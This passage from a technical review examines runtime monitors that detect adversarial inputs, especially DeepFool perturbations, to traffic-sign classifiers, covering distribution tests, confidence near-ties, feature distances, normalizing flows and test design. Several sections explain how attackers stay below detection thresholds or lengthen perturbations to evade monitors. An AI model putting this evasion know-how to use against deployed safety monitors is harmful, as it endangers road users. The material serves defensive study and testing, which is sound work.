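| Corruptions in the test | Distance | Rejected | Wrongly rejected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and fog | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 11 | 0 | 1 |
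| Frost and fog | Wasserstein | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | Wasserstein | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Motion and defocus blur | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Motion and defocus blur | Wasserstein | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The score missed few bad batches, even with blur, which was absent from the calibration data. The batch counts are small, though, and not entirely consistent. The correctly rejected and missed batches should add up to the same total for every distance, but for frost and fog the totals range from 8 to 12.

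Thresholds from one kind of shift did not work well for another. When Farhad and colleagues applied the 2022 thresholds from the left-out class to the images with frost and fog, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance missed 97 bad batches. The Wasserstein distance missed none but wrongly rejected 353. After they retuned the thresholds, every distance missed at least 100 batches. The continuous score missed between 15 and 29 at a comparable setting.

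A curve fitted to foggy images would give DeepFool inputs too low an uncertainty. The curve is accurate only if a given distance from the training data always goes with roughly the same error rate. Fog that makes the classifier mislabel half the images also changes them a great deal, but DeepFool can make it mislabel every image with a much smaller change.

Buffering is also difficult on a real car because the statistical tests assume independent images, and four seconds of video may show a single sign 120 times in the same light. If one pixel has nearly the same value in all 120 frames, its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from widely spread training data is at least 0.5, even without an attack. A monitor with a threshold set for mixed images would raise a false alarm. Filling the buffer with different signs avoids this, but a car that passes a 60 km/h sign every two minutes needs half an hour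 to collect 15. Aslansefat and colleagues warn that buffering may prevent SafeML II from responding in time to a sudden shift.

### Small changes to every pixel value

If a perturbation changes every pixel value in a buffer by at most e, the Wasserstein distance between the buffer and the training data changes by at most e at each pixel. For two equally large sets of values, this distance is the smallest average move that turns one set into the other. Moving each altered value back to its original takes at most e on average, so the altered buffer is within e of the original. By the triangle inequality, the two buffers' distances from the training data then differ by at most e.

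The proof also works with the average change at a pixel instead of the largest. This matters because the L2 version of DeepFool doesn't limit the change to any single value.

In the stop sign example, changing every pixel value by 1.3 levels was enough to reach the boundary with "yield". That change could raise the Wasserstein distance at any pixel by at most 1.3 levels. Harmless buffers vary much more than that. If a pixel's values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 levels, its values in a buffer of 120 independent harmless images are typically about 6 levels away from the training distribution by chance, and in a buffer of 15 they are about 17 levels away.

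The average DeepFool perturbation that Brau and colleagues measured on GTSRB is larger, at about 7 levels per pixel value on a 32 × 32 image. But the perturbations raise a pixel's value in some images and lower it in others, so the distribution at each pixel barely changes. If the changes at a pixel are unrelated to its original value and have a standard deviation of 7 levels, they widen a bell curve from a standard deviation of 50 levels to about 50.5, which changes the Wasserstein distance by only about 0.4 levels.

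Averaging over thousands of pixels removes some of the random variation, but not variation that all pixels share. A cloud that darkens every pixel by 20 levels can change the average distance by up to 20 levels, far more than the perturbation does.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has no such general limit. If a pixel were exactly 0 in every image, raising it to 1 would increase the distance from 0 to 1. But the effect is small when the values are widely spread. For example, shifting a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 levels by 1.3 levels changes the distance by about 0.01.

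A larger buffer could in principle reveal such a shift. A standard test of the average at one pixel, with a 5% false alarm rate, would need about 11,600 independent images to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.3 levels. That is more than six minutes of video at 30 frames per second, and the calculation assumes that the attacker alters every image in the same direction.

Grouping images by predicted label gives SafeML another way to detect the attack. If DeepFool makes the classifier label a stop sign "yield", the image goes into the "yield" buffer, and the monitor compares it with training images of yield signs. Those look very different from a stop sign, however small the perturbation. The limit of e doesn't apply here because it requires the monitor to compare the altered image with the same reference data as the original.

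The advantage is smaller if the new label belongs to a similar sign, as it often does with DeepFool. In the earlier example of two speed limit signs, the images differed by 204 levels in 120 of their 3,072 values. The average difference over all the values is 8 levels, not much more than the chance variation in a buffer of 120 images. A monitor that examines each pixel separately would detect the difference in the digit more easily, if enough of the buffered images were attacked.

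### A few attacked images in a large buffer

Replacing a share q of the images in a buffer changes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by at most q. Each image in a buffer of n accounts for 1/n of the buffer's distribution function, so replacing k of them changes the function by at most k/n = q at any point. The distance is the largest gap between this function and the training data's, so it also changes by at most q.

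Five attacked images in a buffer of 120 can change the distance by at most 5/120, or 0.042. For a single feature and a large training set, the 5% critical value, which harmless buffers exceed only one time in twenty, is about 1.36/√120 = 0.124. The distance for a harmless buffer of this size averages about 0.079. The five images would raise that to at most 0.121, which is too low to trigger an alarm. They could trigger one only if the distance was already above average by chance.

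The next table gives the fewest attacked images that could raise the distance from zero to the critical value.

| Buffer size | 5% critical value | Fewest attacked images | Share of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 0.34 | 6 | 40% |
| 50 | 0.19 | 10 | 20% |
| 120 | 0.124 | 15 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 43 | 4.3% |

A larger buffer can reveal an attack that alters a smaller share of the images, but it needs a larger number of attacked images. Small buffers are therefore better for detecting short attacks, and large buffers are better for detecting attacks that continue at a low rate. An attacker who needs only one wrong label at the right moment can stay below the detection limit for every buffer size in the table.

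Testing many features makes detection even harder. In *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of methods for detecting changes in data, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of features so that all the tests together give a false alarm at most 5% of the time. For 2,700 pixel values and a buffer of 120 images, this raises the critical value from 0.124 to about 0.22, so at least 27 of the images would have to be adversarial to trigger an alarm.

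The limit of q applies to every feature, including those deep inside the network. It doesn't apply to the Wasserstein distance, because a single image with an extreme value can change an average a lot. But for pixel values the two limits multiply, so if 5 images in 120 change by 7 levels per value on average, the Wasserstein distance moves by at most 0.3 levels, averaged over all the pixels.

Tests on other data show the same weakness. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) made artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop. When the changes affected between 0.29% and 0.57% of the data, neither of their two best tests could reliably tell changed data from unchanged. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, applied to each column separately, raised an alarm for every part of the table, changed or not. The researchers traced this to columns that behave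 like identification numbers, whose distributions differed for reasons unrelated to the changes. A monitor for images could have the same problem with features that depend on the time or place of recording.

### Features from the last layer

DeepFool has to change the logits even when it barely changes the pixels. In the stop sign example, it turns a lead of 2 points for "stop" into a lead of about 0.04 for "yield". The classifier then assigns roughly 50% to each label instead of 88% to "stop".

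A monitor could use the top class's lead in score over the second class as its feature. Suppose that this lead is more than 1 point for 95% of harmless signs and less than 0.1 for every DeepFool image. A buffer containing only DeepFool images would then have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of at least 0.95 from the training data. The same buffer might look ordinary to a monitor that compares pixel values.

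Pixels and logits respond differently because DeepFool makes many small pixel changes that add up in the gap between class scores. A monitor that examines one pixel at a time measures only a tiny part of the total change, while features near the end of the network reflect the combined effect.

Experiments with other shifts support using such features. In 2023, Farhad and colleagues took 100 outputs from the last layer of their sign classifier and reduced them to 11 combined features that kept at least 85% of the variance. These features separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones better than pixel values did. However, the monitor is no longer independent of the classifier, so *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes the last-layer method as a model-specific version of SafeML.

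Rabanser and colleagues reached a similar result on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared tests on raw pixels, several kinds of compressed features and the outputs of a trained classifier, and the tests on the classifier's outputs worked best across the shifts they tried. But they do not offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different images produce the same outputs, so an attacker can look for a wrongly classified image whose outputs resemble those of a harmless one. An attacker using DeepFool could start by doubling the perturbation. If the scores are roughly linear, "yield" would then lead by about 2 points, as "stop" did originally.

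### Batch tests with adversarial inputs

Several studies have applied batch tests to other attacks. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared sets of adversarial inputs with sets of harmless ones, using handwritten digits, Android apps and genetic data. It counted an attack as confidently detected with a given batch size only if all 200 repetitions of the test raised an alarm. For most data sets and models, 50 adversarial inputs were enough. An attack that changes a few selected features of a neural network's input took at least 100, and the test never detected adversarial digits made for decision trees.

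These conditions favour a monitor because every input in the suspicious set was adversarial. Rabanser and colleagues also tested sets of 10 to 10,000 images in which FGSM had altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The 10% case is demanding because the altered share, q, limits how far the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can rise. For ten class scores with the Bonferroni correction, a set needs about 300 images before a 10% share could raise the distance from zero to the critical value.

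Tests that compare whole images instead of separate features often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the sum of the average similarity between inputs within each of the two sets, minus twice the average similarity between inputs from different sets. The result is close to zero if the sets come from the same distribution. How well the test works depends on the kernel, the formula for similarity.

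Earlier studies found that the maximum mean discrepancy test failed to distinguish adversarial from natural data. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attribute these failures partly to the usual Gaussian kernel and replace it with one based on a deep network. They also tune the test to maximize its chance of detecting a difference, and use a resampling method that allows for dependence between adversarial inputs. With these changes, the test detected attacks. The improvement from the deep kernel is further evidence that the choice of features matters more than the choice of statistical test.

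Two studies of radio signal classifiers tested the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance directly on classifier outputs. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019) used FGSM to reduce a classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 48.2%, then compared its output probabilities for adversarial and legitimate signals, with control sets of 50 and 200. The test gave a probability close to zero that the two kinds of output came from the same distribution. *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019) repeated the comparison separately for each predicted class, as SafeML does, and again distinguished adversarial from legitimate outputs with 50 samples. Both papers caution that transmission through the air also shifts the outputs, so results for a real receiver would probably differ.

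*Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) comes closest to testing such a monitor on DeepFool inputs. It includes DeepFool among its attacks and uses Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to check whether features derived from a network have the same distribution for adversarial and harmless images. Those tests are meant to justify the features of a detector for single images, so they don't show how a monitor would perform on a stream of mostly harmless signs.

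The FGSM results may not hold for DeepFool. FGSM usually changes the pixels more, so a test on pixel values should detect it more easily. A test on the classifier's outputs may detect DeepFool more easily, because DeepFool leaves the two highest scores nearly equal.

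## Can a monitor recognise a single DeepFool input?

A monitor can often recognise an unmodified DeepFool input, because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's two highest scores are almost equal. An attacker can remove this near-tie by making the perturbation larger. Other monitors look for traces in the pixels. One of them detected strong attacks on traffic signs well, but those attacks used perturbations several times the size of DeepFool's. Many published detectors have failed against attackers who knew about them.

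### The near-tie

Suppose the logit for "stop" is 8 points above the logit for "yield", the nearest class, and both logits change linearly along the perturbation. If we ignore the other classes, softmax gives "yield" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is its lead in points. DeepFool closes the 8-point gap and then lengthens the perturbation by 2%, so "yield" leads by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 points and has a probability of 54%. The table gives the same calculation for longer perturbations.

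| Length relative to the minimum | Lead of "yield" | Probability of "yield" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original image) | −8 | 0.03% |
| 1.02 (DeepFool) | 0.16 | 54% |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1.25 | 2 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 8 | 99.97% |

A monitor that flags every image with a top probability below 90% would flag this one until the perturbation was about 27% longer than the minimum. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because at twice the minimum length the two logits have swapped values, so any threshold that accepts the original image also accepts the attacked one.

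DeepFool itself sometimes goes more than 2% past the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shortened DeepFool perturbations on CIFAR-10, and many still fooled the classifier after losing a tenth of their length. If the boundary is nine-tenths of the way along the perturbation, "yield" ends up with a probability of 71% instead of 54%.

Harmless images can also produce near-ties. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* used DeepFool to measure distances to the boundary on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that ordinary misclassified images were much closer to it on average than correctly classified ones. A monitor for near-ties therefore also catches some ordinary errors, which is useful in a car but means that an alarm is not evidence of an attack. The study also found that the boundary moved closer to the images as standard training went on, so a threshold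 chosen for one version of a network may not suit the next.

In his bachelor thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Gasimov (2026) measured how well confidence works as a warning sign under stronger attacks. He trained six classifiers on each of four traffic-sign data sets and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD, but not DeepFool. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 (L-infinity), or about 25 grey levels.

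The thesis reports each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. With low confidence as the alarm score, the AUROC on GTSRB was between 81% and 95% for FGSM but between 50% and 82% for Auto-PGD. On Synset, a set of computer-generated signs, the AUROC under PGD was below 40% for five of the six classifiers. Those five were usually more confident on attacked images than on harmless ones, so a monitor that accepts high-confidence outputs would have tended to accept the wrong labels.

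### Distance to the decision boundary

A monitor can also measure how far the incoming image is from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation that overshoots it by 2% leaves the image at a fiftieth of its original distance from the boundary. For the GTSRB network of Brau and colleagues, where the average DeepFool perturbation was 1.516, that remaining distance would be about 0.03.

The monitor could run DeepFool on the incoming image to estimate its distance to the decision boundary, although the result is only an upper bound. The root-finding estimate of Brau and colleagues has a proven error limit near the boundary, where unmodified DeepFool inputs lie. They also assign exact ties to a separate output, class 0, to mark the classification as untrustworthy. A monitor for DeepFool inputs would in effect widen that class to include near-ties.

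Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, used a proof instead of an estimate. For each incoming image x, they consider the robustness radius

R(x) = max { η : f(y) = f(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖∞ ≤ η }

which is the largest L-infinity change that cannot alter the label. A verifier, a program that proves properties of a network, checks whether this radius is above a threshold. If it can't prove this, the monitor rejects the image.

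An exact verifier took 11 seconds per check on a network of only about 100 neurons, so Liu and colleagues switched to a faster one. The faster verifier may fail to prove a true statement, which makes the radius look smaller than it is. On the small network, its non-zero results were between 44% and 100% of the exact values. They then tested it on a convolutional MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.62%. The table gives the percentage of images rejected, out of 100 of each kind.

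| Threshold | Correctly classified | Misclassified | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0% | 14% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Like DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, so DeepFool inputs would probably have similarly small radii. The 3% false alarm rate is only three images in a group of 100, so the true rate could be more than twice as high.

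The method was much weaker on CIFAR-10. For a network with an accuracy of 73.66%, the average radius was 0.0017 for both correctly classified images and FGSM images with ε = 0.1. Carlini-Wagner images, with an average radius of 0.0003, were still easy to tell apart from correctly classified ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the network's low accuracy. Another possible reason is that FGSM takes one step of fixed size, which may carry an image well past the boundary. Their MNIST results fit this explanation, since images with ε = 0.1 had larger radii than images with ε = 0.05.

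Each check on the MNIST network took about 0.23 seconds on a desktop processor. A camera running at 30 frames per second records about seven frames in that time. More accurate CIFAR-10 networks contained layer types that verifiers of the time could not handle. For a sign classifier in a moving car, estimating the distance is therefore more practical than proving it, though an estimate gives no guarantee.

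### Agreement after small changes

With little compute, a monitor can test whether an image is close to the boundary by adding random noise and checking whether the label changes. In the earlier example of a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed the label about three times in ten million. A DeepFool version of the same image is only 0.01 past the boundary, so the same noise changes its label 46% of the time. If the monitor classifies 20 noisy copies of the DeepFool image, about nine should get a different label from the image itself.

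Doubling the perturbation puts the image 0.5 past the boundary and brings the probability back to three in ten million. Real boundaries sometimes make the monitor's task easier. *Understanding the Decision Boundary* describes an earlier experiment in which random changes rarely altered the labels of harmless images but altered the labels of most FGSM images. FGSM doesn't look for minimal perturbations, so some larger perturbations must also put images in small regions of the wrong class.

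Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, built a monitor of this kind for aircraft systems. It makes random changes to an image within a fixed L-infinity radius, counts how many leave the label unchanged and flags the image if the count is too low. They chose the radius and the threshold by searching many combinations, using harmless images and images attacked with methods such as PGD. Each class has its own threshold because some classes are much more stable than others. In tests on two standard image networks, the monitor distinguished attacked from harmless images with very high success for some classes but not all.

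Feature squeezing uses fixed changes instead of random ones. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed storing fewer levels per colour or smoothing the image, then comparing the classifier's outputs for the original and altered images. According to the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), the detector flags an image if the distance between the outputs exceeds a threshold. A later variant by Liang and colleagues flags it only if the label changes.

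Suppose the original gap is again 8 points and squeezing removes a quarter of the perturbation. For the DeepFool image, "stop" is then ahead again by about 1.9 points, and the probability of "yield" falls from 54% to 13%. The absolute changes in the two probabilities add up to 0.82, which would exceed any sensible threshold. With the doubled perturbation, "yield" still leads by 4 points after squeezing. Its probability falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%, and the changes add up to 0.035.

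Feature squeezing is one of the few methods with published results on DeepFool. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that it detected DeepFool, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner images, among others, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the attacker was unaware of it. Storing fewer colour levels worked best against attacks measured in L2 or L-infinity, which include DeepFool, while smoothing worked against attacks that change a few pixels strongly. Xu and colleagues did not consider squeezing reliable enough as a defence on its own, so they concentrated on detection.

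Smoothing could change the label of a harmless "speed limit 30" sign that is only 10 pixels high in the camera image, because such a small sign has little detail to lose. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a related method that compares softmax outputs before and after image transformations. Kantaros and colleagues tested it on networks that included LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two classifiers from the sticker experiments.

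### Distances between features

The monitors in the next family compare the features inside the network with those of training images. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice because it allows for features that vary by different amounts. If f is the feature vector of the incoming image, μ_c is the average vector for class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the squared distance to class c is

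(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The monitor takes the distance to the nearest class. A difference in a feature adds less to this distance if the feature varies more within the class. For example, suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an image differs from the class average by 5 in only one of them. The squared distance is 25 if the difference is in the first feature and 0.25 if it is in the second.

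A DeepFool input should look unusual near the end of the network, because its features are between two classes. If the averages for "stop" and "yield" are 8 standard deviations apart, an image halfway between them is 4 from each, which is rare for a harmless image. A larger perturbation can move the features close to the "yield" average, where the distance is small again. Features from earlier layers may still look unusual, so *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses a weighted sum of the distances from all layers. Its experiments included DeepFool images, with a separate measurement at each block of a deep CIFAR-10 network.

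Gasimov's thesis tests the method on traffic signs from GTSRB, using stronger attacks. The Mahalanobis monitor had an AUROC between 90% and 96% for every classifier and attack. A simpler monitor that measures the distance to the 20th nearest training image did about as well, with 89% to 96%. Under PGD and Auto-PGD, both were far better detectors than the classifier's confidence, so these attacks evidently did not make the features look entirely normal.

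### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained only on harmless images may reconstruct an unfamiliar pattern badly, so a monitor can use the average squared reconstruction error as its alarm score. *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* applied this method to a network that outputs a steering angle. The monitor needs no class labels or logits, so it also works for driving systems without a separate classifier.

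The paper sets the threshold at 0.035 and concludes that autoencoders can effectively detect all attacks that fit a perturbation to one image. A rough calculation makes this doubtful for DeepFool. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a typical change of 7 grey levels has an average squared size of (7/255)², or 0.00075. Even if the autoencoder removed the whole perturbation, this would raise the error by only about 2% of the threshold. A change of 25 levels would raise it by about 0.01, less than a third of the threshold. The monitor would flag such images only if their error was already high or the perturbation disrupted the reconstruction as a whole.

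The paper's four measures also omit the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless images that the monitor flags. Its "false detection rate" instead counts attacked images that pass as normal while the steering changes, which most researchers would call missed attacks.

Gasimov tested a variational autoencoder as a monitor on traffic signs from GTSRB, where its AUROC was between 53% and 62%, not much better than guessing. The thesis defines this monitor's score as the uncertainty of the compressed representation rather than the reconstruction error, so the result doesn't show how well reconstruction error would work on signs.

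### The likelihood of an image

Gasimov's own monitor asks how probable the image is under a model of harmless signs. The model is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image x into a list of equally many numbers, z = g(x), through steps that it can reverse exactly. Training adjusts g until the numbers for harmless images follow independent bell curves. The probability density of an image is then

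log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

where p_Z is the density of the bell curves and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around x. The alarm score is −log p(x).

The thesis uses a design called Glow, which repeats three operations. The first rescales each colour or feature channel, and the second mixes the channels with an invertible matrix. The third splits the channels into two halves, leaves one half unchanged and uses it to calculate how to scale and shift the other. The program can undo this step by recalculating the scale and shift from the unchanged half. The flow learns only from harmless images. The threshold is a high percentile of its scores on a separate set of harmless images.

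A flow can detect changes that monitors such as SafeML miss when they examine each pixel separately. For example, two neighbouring pixel values may both vary widely from image to image, while the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 2 levels. If they start equal and a perturbation raises one by 7 levels and lowers the other by 7, each value is still within its usual range, but the difference of 14 levels is seven standard deviations, which adds 7²/2 = 24.5 to the alarm score.

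Gasimov compared this pixel-only flow with a second version that also receives features from the classifier. The table gives the AUROC averaged over six classifiers and three attacks, using features from the first layer. LISA contains American signs, and DFG contains detailed photographs of Slovenian ones.

| Data set | Pixels only | Pixels and features | Comparisons in which features helped |
|---|---|---|---|
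| GTSRB | 99.4% | 98.0% | 0 of 18 |
| LISA | 97.3% | 97.7% | 15 of 18 |
| DFG | 90.3% | 95.1% | 15 of 18 |
| Synset | 97.4% | 98.4% | 9 of 18 |

Gasimov concludes that adding features generally made detection worse, but his results support this only for GTSRB. Over all four data sets, the version with features scored higher in 39 of 72 comparisons, and on DFG the gain was nearly 5 points. He argues that the attack pushes the features towards those of a normal image from the wrong class, so the flow gives them a high likelihood, which outweighs the odd pixels. This explanation fits deeper layers better, since detection became worse when he took the features from later in the network.

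Speed is a stronger argument for the pixel-only version. On LISA, the pixel-only version added 0.3 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, while the version with features added 3 to 22 milliseconds.

The pixel-only flow exceeded 98% against Auto-PGD for only 6 of the 24 combinations of classifier and data set, so the claim that it routinely does so is also too strong. On DFG, its Auto-PGD results ranged from 80% to 94%, and for one classifier the Mahalanobis monitor scored higher under all three attacks. The thesis describes the false alarm rates at 95% detection as low, but its results tables contain only AUROC values.

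Applying these results to DeepFool is risky because its perturbations are much smaller. On a 32 × 32 image, changing every value by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 5.5, more than three times DeepFool's average on the GTSRB network of Brau and colleagues. In the stop sign example, a change of 1.3 levels per value, about a twentieth of Gasimov's budget, was enough.

Ordinary differences in sharpness can hide a small perturbation. Suppose an image consists of 1,536 pairs of neighbouring values like the one above, and every value moves up or down by 1.3 levels at random. The total alarm score rises by about 650, while chance makes it vary by only about 28 between equally sharp images. But a harmless image that is a little sharper, with a typical difference of 3 levels instead of 2, scores about 960 higher. A blurred one, with a typical difference of 1 level, scores about 580 lower, so a blurred sign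 with the perturbation could score almost the same as an ordinary sign without it. The high level of detail in the DFG images may be one reason the pixel-only flow did worst on them.

Likelihood can also mislead in the opposite direction. *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to copy a security classifier, notes that generative models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more likely than their own training data. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can rate images of house numbers as more likely than the photographs. Developers therefore have to check on real data which scores are suspicious.

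A detector trained on attacked images may cope better with small perturbations. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trained one on GTSRB after altering half of the images with a data-poisoning method, which is meant to corrupt a classifier's training. The detector classified 99.97% of test images correctly at a perturbation strength of 16 levels and 99.11% at 4 levels, about a thirtyfold rise in its error rate. However, the test images carried the same kind of perturbation as the training images, so the result doesn't show that such a detector would recognise DeepFool without being trained on it.

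### Attackers who know about the monitor

The attacks in these tests were designed to fool only the classifier. An adaptive attack is designed to fool the monitor too, and many published detectors have failed against one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods*, cited in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), reports such failures. *Understanding the Decision Boundary* reports more broadly that stronger attacks broke most defences soon after publication.

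A single perturbation can fool both a classifier and its monitor. The monitor's alarm score depends on the image, as the class scores do, and some of the many images that the classifier mislabels may also have a low alarm score. DeepFool doesn't search for these images, because it stops at the first wrong label it reaches. A high detection rate on DeepFool inputs therefore shows mainly that the monitor catches an attacker who doesn't try to avoid it.

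Neither Gasimov nor Liu and colleagues tested their monitor against an attacker who knows about it. Gasimov assumes that the attacker has full access to the classifier but knows nothing of the flow, and lists an attacker who knows both as a limitation. He also leaves out stickers and patches, which may hardly affect the overall pixel statistics. Liu and colleagues worried that an informed attacker could produce images with a large robustness radius, so they checked whether the radii of recent images follow a bell curve, as those of correctly classified images did for 25 of their 34 networks. However, when harmless and attacked images arrived in random order, this check accepted some attacked images that the plain threshold would have rejected. They believe that an informed attack would still be very difficult.

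Combining monitors could make evasion harder. An attacker needs a larger perturbation to avoid a near-tie between classes, and a larger perturbation leaves a stronger trace in the pixels. Schotschneider and colleagues recommend combinations because no single monitor covers every risk. They describe a combination that Hacker and colleagues built for traffic signs, in which another model weighs the outputs of several monitors. An attacker who knows all the parts can still look for an image that passes every one of them. Nobody appears to have measured how much larger the perturbation would then have to be for DeepFool inputs on traffic signs.

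## How should a monitor be tested and set if DeepFool inputs are possible?

A monitor should be tested on harmless images, ordinary disturbances and several kinds of attack, because it can do well on any one of these and fail on the others. DeepFool inputs at their minimal length are among the easier attacks to detect, so good results on them are weak evidence that the monitor will detect other attacks. The alarm threshold should be based on how many false alarms the vehicle can tolerate. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% means 1,080 false alarms an hour if the monitor checks every frame.

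### What the test set should contain

| Part of the test set | Possible weakness of a monitor tested only on this part |
|---|---|
| Clean images, including some that the classifier mislabels | It never raises an alarm, which gives it a perfect false alarm rate |
| Natural corruption (fog, snow, blur, sensor noise) at several strengths | It responds only to large pixel changes and misses faint perturbations |
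| Unknown classes, such as foreign signs | It misses altered images of familiar signs |
| DeepFool inputs at minimal length | It detects only near-ties between two classes |
| DeepFool perturbations lengthened by 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% | It misses stickers and perturbations that end in other regions |
| Other attacks, such as PGD, Carlini-Wagner and stickers | It misses attacks designed to avoid it |
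| An adaptive attack | It flags a large share of harmless images |

Results on one kind of corruption may not carry over to another. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 sets of altered or unfamiliar images. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. On GTSRB, a monitor that tries to reconstruct each image scored 0.81 in heavy snow, 0.19 under FGSM and −0.28 in heavy fog. Testing it only on snow would have missed that it did worse than guessing in fog.

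The published table also gives this monitor a false positive rate of 0% for snow and 93% for fog. The difference is odd because a false positive is an alarm on a clean image, and the weather in the other images shouldn't affect it. The rates may have been calculated with clean images as the ones to detect, which would mean the monitor missed 93% of the foggy images.

Testing on classes absent from the training data can reveal failures in a monitor that works well on DeepFool inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned a probability above 95% to some digit. A monitor that flags every top probability below 90% would catch a typical minimal DeepFool input but accept all of those 4,000 pictures.

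If a car has several monitors, they should be tested both separately and together, because each may be designed to catch different errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three monitors built for a network that detects runways from an aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range, the second checks each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and the third compares the network's internal features with those of correct detections. The paper classes adversarial attacks as errors on inputs that resemble the training data, and only the third monitor is meant to catch those errors.

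An adaptive attack looks for the shortest perturbation r that satisfies two conditions:

label(x + r) ≠ label(x) and s(x + r) ≤ τ

where s is the monitor's alarm score and τ is its threshold. The most informative result is how much longer this perturbation is than one that fools the classifier alone. In the earlier example with a lead of 8 points, a 90% confidence threshold forced the attacker to make the perturbation about 27% longer than the minimum, which is not much protection.

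The tester also has to make sure the adaptive attack is a serious attempt to evade the monitor. Some monitors add random noise or round the colours, so their alarm score has no useful gradient. An attack that relies on that gradient will fail even if many images could evade the monitor. The tester can instead average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, or search for evading images by querying the monitor repeatedly.

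### Preparing the attacked images

Before the test, testers should clip every attacked image to the permitted range, round it to the camera's format, and then run the classifier on it again. Rounding can restore the original label, as it did in the GoogLeNet example, in which case the image is no longer a successful attack.

Unrounded images can also make a monitor look better than it is. If clean images contain only whole grey levels and attacked ones contain fractions, a trained detector can learn to recognise the fractions. It would then score 100% in the laboratory but miss every attack in images from a real camera. The same can happen if the tester saves only one group as JPEG files. Both groups should go through the same cropping, resizing and compression.

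Testers should also report failed attacks, separately from the monitor's detections. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 correctly classified signs. DeepFool reaches its step limit on 100, and rounding restores the correct label on another 300, which leaves 600 successful attacks. If the monitor catches 300 of these, its detection rate is 50%. Counting the 400 failed attacks as detections would raise the rate to 70%. The tester should then try another attack on those 400 signs.

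The test images should come from different physical signs than the training images. Dario and colleagues divided their data by runway because photographs of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak information from training to validation. Consecutive frames of the same traffic sign are at least as alike as those photographs.

### Attacks caught and errors caught

A monitor can detect every attack and still miss errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 clean images, of which the classifier mislabels 20, and 1,000 attacked images, of which it mislabels 600. A monitor that flags all the attacked images and no clean ones catches 600 of the 620 errors, or 97%. It also discards the 400 correct labels on images where the attack failed.

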